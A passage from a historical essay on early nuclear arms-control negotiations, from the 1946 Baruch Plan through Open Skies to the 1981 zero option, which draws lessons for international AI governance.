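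Baruch's important addition was punishment for violations. The American delegation listed the offences: having or using an atomic bomb illegally, having or separating material fit for one, seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence, wilfully obstructing the Authority's work, and running a dangerous project without a licence. The Security Council would decide how to respond, and no country could veto its decision. Baruch told the commission on 14 June, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could block such a decision, even one against itself.

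Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed this clause when Baruch showed it to them. They conceded that their plan could only give warning of a violation, but they thought absolute security was unattainable. Baruch replied that the warning might be as short as three months, which was too little time for the Security Council to debate. Truman sided with Baruch.

Baruch's clause reversed American policy on the veto. During the drafting of the UN Charter in 1945, American experts looked for a way to let the Security Council act on security matters over a permanent member's objection. They gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American troops into action without its consent. In 1948 a Senate committee repeated that all the great powers would vigorously oppose losing their veto over the use of force. On paper the clause exposed the United States and the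 Soviet Union to the same risk, but in practice the Soviet Union was more exposed because the United States could count on a majority in the United Nations.

Baruch opened his speech by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", according to Williams (2005) in an article for the Carnegie Endowment. He said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once an adequate system of control was working, but he gave no date and did not define "adequate". Until governments ratified a treaty, the United States would share only the information that negotiators needed to understand the subject.

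*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the case for its lessons about AI, calls this order of steps a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could learn where the Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, whom Truman later asked to leave the cabinet, made the same complaint at the time. He said that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both before the Americans decided whether to continue.

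### Gromyko's plan compared with Baruch's

Gromyko wanted his ban to be a permanent convention open to all countries. Governments would destroy their existing bombs within three months of the convention taking effect and, within six months, pass laws punishing violations as a crime against humanity, so each government would police itself. One committee would then discuss the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure countries complied. Nogee, whose later book on Soviet atomic policy Wu quotes, thought this was only a few principles with a deliberately vague promise of control, rather than a plan.

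| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Sequence** | Control first, in stages that begin with a uranium survey; the bombs go last, with no date | Ban first; all bombs destroyed within three months; control comes later |
| **Inspection** | International inspectors with free access | No inspectors yet; a committee studies the question |
| **Veto** | No veto over punishment | The veto stays |
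| **Ownership** | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants and licenses the rest | No international ownership |

The three-month deadline comes closest to being a joker clause. It would have required nothing of the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, and would have removed the Americans' main counterweight to the Soviet army before any inspectors were at work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept and made the proposal for propaganda, and perhaps to learn about the American programme. But Moscow surely wanted the American bombs destroyed, so the demand was probably also sincere.

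It is harder to tell whether Baruch's veto clause was a joker, a term included to make the other side refuse. The rest of his plan could have worked without it, as Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all argued. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, even by going to war, and no Security Council vote would stop them. By that reasoning, the clause added almost nothing to anyone's security and gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and thinks Baruch designed the whole plan as propaganda. However, Baruch had pressed for penalties in private, with no public to impress, against the advice of the plan's own drafters. He had even wanted to extend his proposal to all weapons, until Byrnes stopped him. He seems to have meant the clause sincerely, although it had much the same effect as a joker.

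International ownership is even harder to call a joker, because its drafters believed in it and had chosen it partly with Moscow in mind. When one of Baruch's aides said he preferred to rely more on inspection, Acheson answered that the Russians would never accept inspection as the main safeguard. They did not accept ownership either, and Gromyko called it "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let an outside body interfere in a country's internal affairs.

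It is unclear whether the United States would have signed its own plan if the Soviet Union had accepted it. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on arms control at the State Department, later wrote that by January 1947 the American army had shrunk so much that Soviet acceptance would have left the United States "naked". He thought this might explain why the Americans never specified when they would give up their bombs.

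### From the first rejection to the December vote

In July Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals, in whole or in part. He said international inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. That same month the United States tested an atomic bomb at Bikini, in the Pacific, which probably made its promises to disarm less convincing.

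The political committee was stuck, so the commission waited for its scientists. In October the scientists, who had deliberately left politics out, reported that they saw no technical reason why control should be impossible. The Soviet member accepted this only "hypothetically", saying that the Americans had supplied most of the information and had held much back.

Later that month a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, spoke privately with Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch. The Department of Energy reports that Sobolev said his government was not interested in Baruch's proposals and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that the Russians would not accept inspection even if the United States stopped producing bombs. This is useful evidence because Sobolev was not speaking to a public audience, but it comes from American notes of a single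 conversation.

Both governments also used the talks to assign blame. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946) reported that Soviet newspapers had quoted most of Gromyko's speech but had not yet told their readers anything about Baruch's plan except that six other governments approved of it. In October Baruch asked an American audience why their country alone should disarm for the sake of good will. Later that month Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, told the General Assembly that Baruch's plan was a device to preserve the American monopoly, and he proposed general disarmament, which Byrnes had kept out of the plan.

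By December Baruch wanted a vote that would force the Soviets to take a clear position. TIME reported that he gave Gromyko three days to agree, and that most of the commission opposed Baruch. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands disliked the Americans' inflexibility, and only Australia and Brazil still supported an immediate decision. Baruch then accepted a Canadian amendment that sent his text back to a working committee to bring its wording into line with a disarmament resolution that mentioned neither punishment nor vetoes. The amendment passed ten to none. Poland abstained, and Gromyko said he was not taking part in the discussion.

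The concession changed little, since the final report still contained Baruch's principles. The commission adopted it on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, and sent it to the Security Council the next day. Some histories give 31 December as the date of the vote. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so the commission's vote did not bring it into force. Baruch resigned soon afterwards.

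### What Stalin's files show

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, uses published cables between Molotov and Stalin from these months to trace how Moscow worked out its position. On 12 October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense". He wrote that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

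Molotov's disarmament proposal in the General Assembly still included no provision for control, and the Americans attacked it for that. On 7 November he asked Stalin's permission to add a call for permanent international control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed two days later, but he wanted control of atomic energy kept separate from control of other arms. When Molotov wanted to adjust the wording at the end of the month, he asked Stalin again.

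In early December the Americans circulated a draft resolution on arms reduction. Molotov advised Stalin to accept it as a basis and amend it, and Stalin agreed but insisted on particular phrases. On 14 December the Assembly's First Committee unanimously adopted a text with most of Molotov's wording. The two governments could work from a single American draft even while they were deadlocked in the Atomic Energy Commission. But the resolution urged the Security Council to act quickly, and voting for it did not require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors.

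Holloway warns against reading the cables as evidence that Stalin wanted a deal. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he wanted to stop the United States from using its monopoly for political advantage, so it made sense for him to criticise Baruch while offering a reasonable-looking alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up his. The first Soviet reactor started up six days before the December vote.

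The cables mostly cover the last three months of 1946, when positions had already hardened, and Gromyko was speaking from memory. We can't tell from these sources how Stalin would have answered a different American proposal in June. They do show that public criticism could shift the Soviet position, or at least its stated position on control.

### The Soviet control proposals and the impasse

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko put forward the details that his first plan had lacked. An International Control Commission with its own inspectors would have access to mines, plants and stocks of nuclear material in every country. It would check accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and carry out special investigations when it suspected a violation. But it would inspect only at intervals, every plant would stay in national hands, and it could only recommend action to the Security Council, where the veto remained.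 The ban on weapons would also have to take effect before governments agreed the treaty on control.

The next day Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in Paris that this was a real concession. He put the chances of a general agreement at perhaps one in fifty, up from one in ten thousand, and thought the Soviet plan would have had great influence a year earlier. But the Western delegates were already working out the details of the American plan, and they spent many sessions on questions such as who should own uranium still in the ground. Even so, Goldschmidt and three other experts advised that the Soviet proposals could neither prevent the diversion of material nor detect secret plants, and on 5 April 1948 the commission rejected them by nine votes to two.

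On 17 May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, the commission reported an impasse. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and in the autumn the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions. Wu judges that the vote was more useful as propaganda than for reaching an agreement. In a directive of November 1948, included in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the Soviet Union told its delegates that the quotas on atomic production the Americans and British wanted would be useless without a ban on atomic weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the Assembly suspended the commission's work that November.

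Goldschmidt later wondered whether he had helped waste a chance. The inspections the Soviet Union proposed in 1947 went further in some ways than those of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection of their nuclear industry. For instance, the Soviet plan would have covered uranium mines, which the later system left out. He did not think either power would have given up the bomb in 1948, but he hoped serious talks might have led to an early treaty that left two countries with small arsenals. He also acknowledged that the Politburo may have offered inspection because it knew the West would not accept its condition that the bomb be banned first.

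### How much Baruch's rigidity mattered

Baruch's critics had a good case against his diplomacy. TIME called the American plan sound but complained that Baruch treated the slightest suggestion of change as a sacrilege, which gave the Russians some excuse for crying blackmail. Bechhoefer thought the fight over the veto let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", by defending the UN Charter instead of explaining what inspection it would accept. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that Baruch had oversold the veto clause to the American public and left himself little room to drop it. A public commitment is supposed to make the other side concede by making it hard for the negotiator to retreat, but the Soviets had no intention of giving way.

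Bechhoefer also pointed to an opportunity in 1947, when the Soviets proposed that the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The other delegates could have asked which cases, and moved the argument from the veto to the less sensitive subject of what the control body might do. Baruch had already resigned by then, and the ten governments that had voted for his text had their own reasons to defend it, although Wu blames Baruch for the missed opportunity.

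A more flexible American negotiator could probably have found out sooner what the Soviets would offer, and kept Canada and Britain happier. He is much less likely to have secured a ban, since dropping the veto clause would not have settled the dispute over sequence. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes, and they think that by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration was itself negotiating only for propaganda. Judging whether any agreement was possible also requires looking at the later cases.

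### What AI governance researchers have taken from the case

After Hiroshima, the American government officially proposed that an international body should own the world's most dangerous atomic plants, an idea that would have seemed naive in ordinary times. Zaidi and Dafoe's first lesson is that they think another frightening technology could make radical proposals respectable again. But they found that much of the support in 1946 was shallow. Some officials backed international control only as long as the United States gave up nothing important. Others came to it late. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for it in cabinet just before he retired, and Zaidi and Dafoe suggest looking for allies among officials who are about to leave office.

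They also blame secrecy for poor decisions. In January 1946 American war planners assumed that they had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. General Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, but it needed only four. Officials who believed him had little reason to make concessions because they thought they could wait. Any government that overestimates its lead could make the same mistake.

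Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection scheme could have revealed enough to reassure the Americans without exposing the Soviet Union to what it saw as a mortal danger. They conclude that international control would have needed very different circumstances, such as rough equality in both nuclear and conventional forces. They caution that this is one case, and that AI differs from the bomb in important ways: private companies develop most of it, it is harder for outsiders to monitor, and its military value has no obvious ceiling.

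*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Most of those that discuss the Baruch Plan treat it as a warning. Among these, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not regard any AI proposal as fair if it does the same for one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers agreed on once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. Emery-Xu and colleagues are more hopeful about the 1946 model and want to revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for new technologies, though they admit that governments would have to give up a good deal of sovereignty.

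Boudreaux's reading fits the American timetable well, and Wallace said much the same in 1946. It explains less about Stalin, who had started his bomb programme before anyone showed him a plan and would probably have continued it under a fairer one. A rival has good reason to refuse a proposal that protects the proposer's lead, but it may still refuse a fairer one.

Hatz argues that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even where the two differ, because we can learn from it which nuclear policies would not work for AI. Counting weapons is one example. In 1946 the Americans had so few bombs that, in Goldschmidt's view, they could not have hidden a significant number. AI negotiators, by contrast, would have to start with something digital, hard to detect and already in use around the world.

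## Open Skies and the Soviet disarmament offer of 1955

In 1954 the United Nations moved its disarmament talks into a private subcommittee of five countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. That June, Britain and France proposed to cut troops and ban nuclear weapons in stages. According to a speech in UN records, the Soviet Union at first refused to consider the plan and repeated its old demand for a one-third cut in all armies. In September it accepted the British-French paper as a basis for discussion, but its delegates were inflexible again when the talks resumed in February 1955.

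### The offer of 10 May

On 10 May 1955 the Soviet Union gave the Subcommittee a plan that adopted much of the Western position. It would limit the United States, the Soviet Union and China to between 1 and 1.5 million troops each, and Britain and France to 650,000 each. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* records that the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, acknowledged in July that these were Western figures and suggested that other countries keep no more than 150,000 to 200,000 troops.

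Under the Soviet plan, governments would make half the cuts in 1956 and the rest in 1957. The ban on nuclear weapons would begin when they had completed three-quarters of the cuts. This formula came from Britain and France. In Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament, the delegate Anthony Nutting dates the two countries' paper on the ban to 19 April, three weeks before the Soviet plan.

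The Soviet Union also offered international control posts at large ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields, where inspectors could see an army gathering for an attack. It conceded that a government could make nuclear weapons without inspectors finding out, according to an American chronology put online by the rights group ICAAD.

Other terms were harder for the West to accept. The plan called for an early halt to nuclear tests with no means of checking it, the closure of foreign military bases, and the withdrawal of troops from Germany. West Germany had joined NATO days before, which gave Moscow a clear reason to raise the demands about bases and troops. The demand about bases could have been a joker clause, since the United States depended on foreign bases far more than the Soviet Union did.

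Western diplomats still took the offer seriously. A British Foreign Office spokesman said it seemed to take several Western proposals into account and needed close study, according to *Comment on Plan*, a New Zealand newspaper report in Papers Past. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, said he was gratified that the Soviet Union had largely accepted ideas the West had long put forward.

### Why Washington did not accept

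In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990), Matthew Evangelista argues from declassified American documents that the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms by May 1955, but that the United States did not want an agreement. He calls this situation Deadlock, a game in which at least one state would rather have both sides arm than have both disarm. Better offers or more trust can help two states in a prisoner's dilemma, where both would gain from a deal, but they can't help much in Deadlock, because no deal is acceptable to both states.

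The minutes of President Eisenhower's National Security Council support part of this argument. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's special assistant for disarmament, had begun reviewing American policy before the Soviet offer. On 26 May he recommended that the United States stop proposing to eliminate nuclear weapons, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 250th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955). Under his plan, the United States would keep its large nuclear force for a first phase of five or perhaps ten years, while both powers stopped expanding their bombers and missiles. Eisenhower broadly agreed, but worried that if the Russians learned what Washington was considering, they would treat it as their minimum and press for more concessions.

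Moscow had therefore accepted a Western goal that Washington was about to abandon. At the Geneva summit in July, the American delegation kept a nuclear ban out of the instructions to the foreign ministers without the public noticing. The British and French had said they were in no position to oppose including it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Secretary of State John Foster Dulles's relief that the government now had time to prepare public opinion.

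Washington had also come to regret its troop figures. On 6 September 1955 Stassen told the Subcommittee that the United States was placing a reservation on all its earlier positions on levels of armament, so it no longer stood by the ceilings that the Soviet Union had accepted in May. The following March it proposed a first-stage ceiling of 2.5 million troops instead. In June 1957 Stassen told Dulles, in *Letter From the President's Special Assistant (Stassen) to the Secretary of State*, that he was glad Washington could "at last get rid of" its 1952 paper proposing 1 to 1.5 million.

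Even a government that wanted a reliable treaty might have refused to sign the Soviet plan, which required a complete nuclear ban although Moscow admitted that nobody could verify one. Control posts at railway junctions could not find hidden bombs. But the difficulty of verifying a nuclear ban does not explain why Washington withdrew its troop ceilings, since inspectors could count soldiers more easily than bombs. Evangelista's case is strong on American preferences but weaker on how close the two sides were, because they had not settled what inspectors could see or do, and Moscow never had to show how much access it would allow.

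Evangelista also used the case to question the theory of graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction (GRIT). Under GRIT, a government facing a distrustful rival should try a reciprocated step, a limited act of restraint that it takes alone and invites the other side to match. The Soviet Union announced a cut of 640,000 troops in August 1955 and another of 1.2 million in May 1956. Neither led Washington to return to its old ceilings. The cuts also freed workers for Soviet industry, so American officials had some reason to doubt that they were a concession. Evangelista puts more weight on domestic pressure in the United States to keep arming, which Moscow's conciliatory gestures did little to reduce.

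### How Open Skies began

In June 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, who advised Eisenhower on psychological strategy, gathered a panel of experts at Quantico, Virginia, to prepare ideas for the summit. The panel recommended letting aircraft fly freely over both countries and having each side inspect the other's military installations, suggestions that became Open Skies.

Charles Taquey, a government staff member, attacked the panel's work within days. In his *Critique of the Quantico Papers* (1955), he complained that the panel's members recoiled from any concession to Moscow. He thought it beneath the president's dignity to make proposals that Washington knew the enemy would reject, and he warned that such proposals would divide the allies. He also predicted, wrongly, that a purely technical plan about inspection and overflights would fail to capture people's imagination.

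Dulles had a different complaint, that the president should not be getting this kind of advice from outside the State Department. According to his *Memorandum of a Conversation* (Dulles, 1955), he told Rockefeller this on 12 July, when Rockefeller gave him a booklet for the president called "Psychological Strategy at Geneva". Rockefeller offered to give up his job if there was no real role for him. A week later, Rockefeller, Stassen and several senior military officials telegraphed Eisenhower from Paris to recommend the overflight proposal. Eisenhower and Dulles then worked it into the president's speech. They kept it secret from most of their own delegation and gave the British and French only hints.

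Eisenhower did test the general idea of inspection in private. Over lunch on 20 July he asked Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister and a wartime friend, whether inspectors could visit large installations such as airfields and missile factories. Zhukov said this would be entirely possible and that he agreed in principle, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President's Luncheon* (1955). But Zhukov kept returning to force reductions and the abolition of nuclear weapons. Eisenhower did not mention aerial photography in the recorded discussion of inspection.

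### Geneva and Khrushchev's reply

On the afternoon of 21 July, Bulganin opened the summit's discussion of disarmament by restating the May offer and asking what the Western governments thought of it. Eisenhower replied with a new proposal, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would give each other a complete blueprint of their military establishments, then let each other photograph them from the air. He said this would guard against a massive surprise attack and make a broader system of inspection and disarmament easier to achieve.

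The French premier, Edgar Faure, said the speech opened a new course in disarmament. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, praised it too, then added his own plan for joint inspection on both sides of the line dividing Europe. Faure proposed publishing military budgets and force levels. By the end of the session the leaders had four proposals and asked their foreign ministers to decide how to handle them.

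Bulganin had been polite about the American speech, but at the buffet afterwards Nikita Khrushchev, the Communist Party leader, rejected the proposal. Charles Bohlen's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) called the Soviet reaction "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that overflights would merely help the two countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. He argued that overflights would leave existing weapons in place and might allow more. Zhukov, who had accepted inspection in principle the day before, agreed with him.

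A week later Eisenhower told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had called the proposal mainly propaganda and asked him to accept the Soviet inspection plan of 10 May. Eisenhower said he had offered to accept it if the Soviets would accept his, and that Khrushchev had left without answering. Bohlen's note mentions neither the accusation of propaganda nor the offered exchange. According to the note, Khrushchev said he believed Eisenhower was sincere. Bohlen's version of the conversation is probably more reliable, since he was the American ambassador to Moscow and wrote it for the official files. But it was brief, and Eisenhower may have remembered something Bohlen left out.

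Khrushchev had good reason to suspect an intelligence motive. Soviet officials could learn a great deal about American bases from public maps and newspapers, while the Soviet government kept such information secret, so equal access would have given the Americans more new information. Eisenhower had also approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, in 1954, and it began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum for Record* (1956) reports that he wanted flights to proceed at the maximum rate until the first evidence that the Soviets were tracking them.

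The public relations motive is just as clear from Rockefeller's booklet, and Dulles told the council that the summit had put the Soviet Union on the defensive. But he urged his colleagues not to treat Open Skies as a propaganda stunt. He wanted to send Moscow a detailed note and hold off criticising it for at least a month. Neither motive rules out a sincere interest in arms control. Photographs of Soviet airfields would be useful to spies, but they would also make a surprise attack harder to prepare. Congress's support for the plan was less certain. Senator William Knowland, a leading Republican, was already worried that Soviet planes might drop nuclear bombs during supposedly peaceful flights.

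### Cameras against control posts

The Soviet Union responded to the American proposal for aerial inspection with its existing plan for inspection posts on the ground. Each side proposed the kind of inspection that addressed what it feared most. Large armies had invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and Eisenhower noted that the Russians were preoccupied with land warfare and the movement of such armies. The Americans worried more about bombers, and aerial cameras could find airfields across the Soviet Union, where foreigners could not travel freely.

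These plans could have worked together, and Washington moved some way towards combining them. On 7 October it offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, which would cover American bases overseas. Four days later Eisenhower wrote to Bulganin that he would accept Soviet-style ground teams alongside the flights. Yet in November the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, still objected that the plan left out American bases and allies and had no ground posts, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*. He also said it would neither stop the arms race nor reduce the danger of war. Washington had largely met the objections about bases and posts, but had offered no firm date for cutting weapons.

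The General Assembly voted 56 to 7 in December to give priority to both inspection plans. According to the ICAAD chronology, the Soviet bloc opposed the resolution. In March 1956 the United States suggested trying aerial inspection over a strip of each country 300 miles long and 100 miles wide, but Moscow refused. That November, the Soviet government said it would consider aerial photography up to 800 kilometres on either side of the dividing line in Europe. A NATO (1956) paper called this the only substantive new feature of the Soviet statement.

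By spring 1957 the two governments were arguing about which areas to photograph. The Americans complained that one Soviet proposal would open 77 per cent of the United States, including nuclear test sites and many air bases, in return for a less developed 32 per cent of the Soviet Union. This was an ordinary bargaining dispute, and it showed how far the Soviets had moved since their flat refusal at Geneva. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) still treats Open Skies as a failed attempt at great-power cooperation, since the two governments never agreed on a zone.

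### Stassen's informal paper

Some of this movement came in private. In May 1957 Stassen told the National Security Council that in a series of "plain talking" sessions in London, Soviet delegates had dropped the propaganda of earlier meetings, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 324th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). Eisenhower approved a new negotiating position on 25 May. Six days later Stassen read a 35-point paper explaining it to the Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, then gave him a copy.

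Stassen's *Informal Memorandum From the Chairman of the Delegation* outlined troop ceilings of 2.5 million, with possible later cuts to 2.1 and then 1.7 million. The United States would consider a ten-month halt to nuclear tests if the Soviet Union would consider ending the production of bomb fuel in 1959. The nuclear powers would move some existing fuel to peaceful uses, and every other country would give up the right to make nuclear weapons.

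Britain was one of the countries with most to lose, because it had just begun testing hydrogen bombs and had made much less bomb fuel than the superpowers. An early end to production could leave it with a small arsenal for good. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan learned of the paper on 1 June and protested to Eisenhower two days later. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his letter quotes him as distressed "that we were not told in advance". He pointed out that Stassen had briefed NATO representatives only three days before the meeting without mentioning that he planned to give Zorin a document. The French foreign minister also objected.

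In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Dulles (1957) told Stassen that he had exceeded his authority in both substance and procedure. He then telephoned Macmillan and said that Stassen had orders to try to get the paper back, or else make clear that it was not an authorised statement of the American position. He feared that the Soviets would use the paper to embarrass any ally that refused to agree to it. A second State Department *Editorial Note* records the call, including Dulles's remark that a British minister had already cleared the points Macmillan objected to.

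Stassen denied in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* (1957) that he had presented any formal proposals. He said the allies had discussed the outline and agreed that he should begin talking to the Soviets. Newspapers had reported that the West German chancellor already knew the new position, and further silence might have driven Zorin away. Stassen thought a written text would prevent mistakes in translation. He added that he had drafted it to give more propaganda advantage to the United States than to the Soviet Union.

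The paper did no obvious harm with Moscow. Stassen believed it had helped draw out Soviet acceptance of inspection posts for a nuclear test ban, although the timing alone can't prove that. United Nations records show that the Western powers publicly proposed the same three troop ceilings later in 1957. But they did not agree on a joint package until 29 August, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The Subcommittee stopped meeting in September and never resumed.

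Britain and France praised Open Skies although Eisenhower had not told them about it in advance, but Stassen caused a crisis even after consulting them on an outline of his paper. One reason is that Open Skies, as first proposed, gave away nothing that belonged to an ally. Stassen's paper dealt with Britain's future as a nuclear power, and he gave the Soviets this written American position before Washington or its allies had approved it. A private channel needs an agreed rule about who may put terms in writing and who must see them first.

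### The treaty of 1992

President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies in a speech on 12 May 1989. The day before, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had surprised Bush's secretary of state with an offer to withdraw some nuclear weapons from Europe, so Bush's proposal was also part of a public contest of offers. But Bush invited the allies of both superpowers to take part, and in January 1990 Canada and Hungary carried out a trial flight over Hungary.

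Delegations from NATO and the Warsaw Pact began drafting a treaty in Ottawa that February. Soviet negotiators wanted to close some areas to flights, limit the sensors and have all countries share one fleet of aircraft. The talks stalled in Budapest that spring. They made rapid progress only after the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, when Soviet and then Russian negotiators dropped most of these demands. Governments did not sign the treaty until March 1992 (Swissinfo, 2025).

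| | **Eisenhower's first offer, 1955** | **Open Skies Treaty, 1992** |
|---|---|---|
| **Countries** | The United States and the Soviet Union | NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries |
| **Flights** | No stated limit | Annual quotas, with up to 42 flights over the United States and 42 over Russia and Belarus together |
| **Sensors** | No agreed standard | Agreed types available to every member, with cameras limited to a resolution of 30 centimetres |
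| **Photographs** | Each side keeps its own | Any member can buy copies |
| **Military blueprints** | Full exchange | None |

The limit on cameras let members tell a tank from a truck without giving them the detail of the best spy satellites. A country receiving a flight could also insist on supplying the aircraft, and its own staff flew on board. These rules addressed Khrushchev's complaint about espionage in a way that Eisenhower's first offer had not, but by then much else had changed:

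- Both superpowers had photographed each other from satellites for about thirty years, so aircraft revealed much less to them. The treaty was more valuable to smaller countries without satellites.
- Moscow had already accepted foreign inspectors under other agreements, and a treaty of 1990 required large cuts in conventional forces in Europe. Photographs could now help check real reductions, which was the link Khrushchev had found missing.
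- The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and its former members wanted their own information about their neighbours' armies. By the time governments signed the treaty, the Soviet Union no longer existed.

The treaty took effect in 2002, and its members made more than 1,500 flights over the next two decades. Disputes grew as relations between Russia and the West worsened. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia's breakaway regions, and left the treaty in November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to share photographs from their flights with the United States. It said it had not received adequate guarantees and left in December 2021.

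## The missile offers that failed in 1983 and the treaty of 1987

Open Skies took 37 years to become a treaty, but another American proposal that Soviet leaders at first dismissed took only six. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of nuclear missiles in Western Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped similar missiles it already had. Moscow refused, and two years later its delegates walked out of the talks. In December 1987 the two governments signed a treaty on nearly the same terms. Because the terms hardly changed, the case is useful for studying what else made agreement possible.

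### The dual-track decision

The Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20 missile in the mid-1970s. It was mobile and accurate, carried three nuclear warheads, and could fly about 3,100 miles, far enough to threaten all of Western Europe but not the United States. The superpowers' arms talks did not cover the SS-20 because they dealt with longer-range weapons. In October 1977 Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, warned that these talks were making the American promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons less believable.

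Under NATO's dual-track decision of 12 December 1979, the United States would start deploying 572 missiles in Western Europe by the end of 1983 and meanwhile negotiate with Moscow to reduce Soviet missiles. According to Talbott's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, a January 1983 report in Time magazine, 464 of the 572 were slow, low-flying cruise missiles for five countries. The other 108 were Pershing II ballistic missiles for West Germany, which could hit the western Soviet Union in less than eight minutes. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershings could kill them before they had time to react. American specialists thought the missiles lacked both the range and the accuracy to do that, but never convinced the Soviet leaders.

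Under this arrangement, Moscow could stop the missiles either by reaching an agreement with Washington or by persuading voters in the host countries, whose governments could still refuse to take them. Soviet voters had no similar way to block the SS-20s, so both superpowers wrote their proposals largely for Western Europeans.

The United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about which missiles to count. Soviet negotiators wanted to count British and French nuclear forces on the Western side, since these could also hit the Soviet Union. Britain and France refused to let the Americans bargain over their weapons, and the United States refused to count them.

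### The freeze and the zero option

Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called for a moratorium on nuclear weapons in Europe. NATO had not yet deployed any of its 572 planned missiles, so a moratorium would have stopped all of them and left the Soviet SS-20s in place. The proposal still sounded even-handed and appealed to the growing Western peace movement.

Soviet negotiators later added cuts to their proposed freeze. They said each side had about 1,000 medium-range missiles and bombers in Europe, and offered to reduce each total to 600 by 1985 and 300 by 1990, as Time reported. The Western total included British and French weapons, and the plan still barred all the new American missiles. Washington could not accept it without abandoning NATO's decision to deploy those missiles and giving up the independence of two allies.

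Reagan announced the zero option on 18 November 1981, in a speech broadcast live to Western Europe. The United States would cancel its 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. The idea came from Europe, but Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, had extended it to the SS-20s in Soviet Asia, arguing that Moscow could move them within range of Europe. Secretary of State Alexander Haig had preferred to let the Soviets keep some SS-20s and to deploy an equal number of American warheads. Reagan chose Perle's version, partly because he liked its simplicity.

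Western Europeans welcomed the speech. Even Michael Foot, the British Labour leader, who wanted no American missiles in Britain, admitted that people could understand the proposal. But it looked absurdly one-sided to Moscow, and the Foreign Service Journal (2012) compared it to trading a bucket of ashes for a bucket of diamonds. By early 1983 the Soviet Union had 333 SS-20s and 280 of the older missiles, and the zero option would have required it to scrap all 613 in return for the United States cancelling missiles it had not yet deployed.

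### Whether Washington wanted a refusal

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told a National Security Council meeting on 13 October 1981 that the Soviets would certainly reject the proposal. He added that whether they rejected or accepted it, the United States would "be shown as the White Hats", according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter in a biography of the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze.

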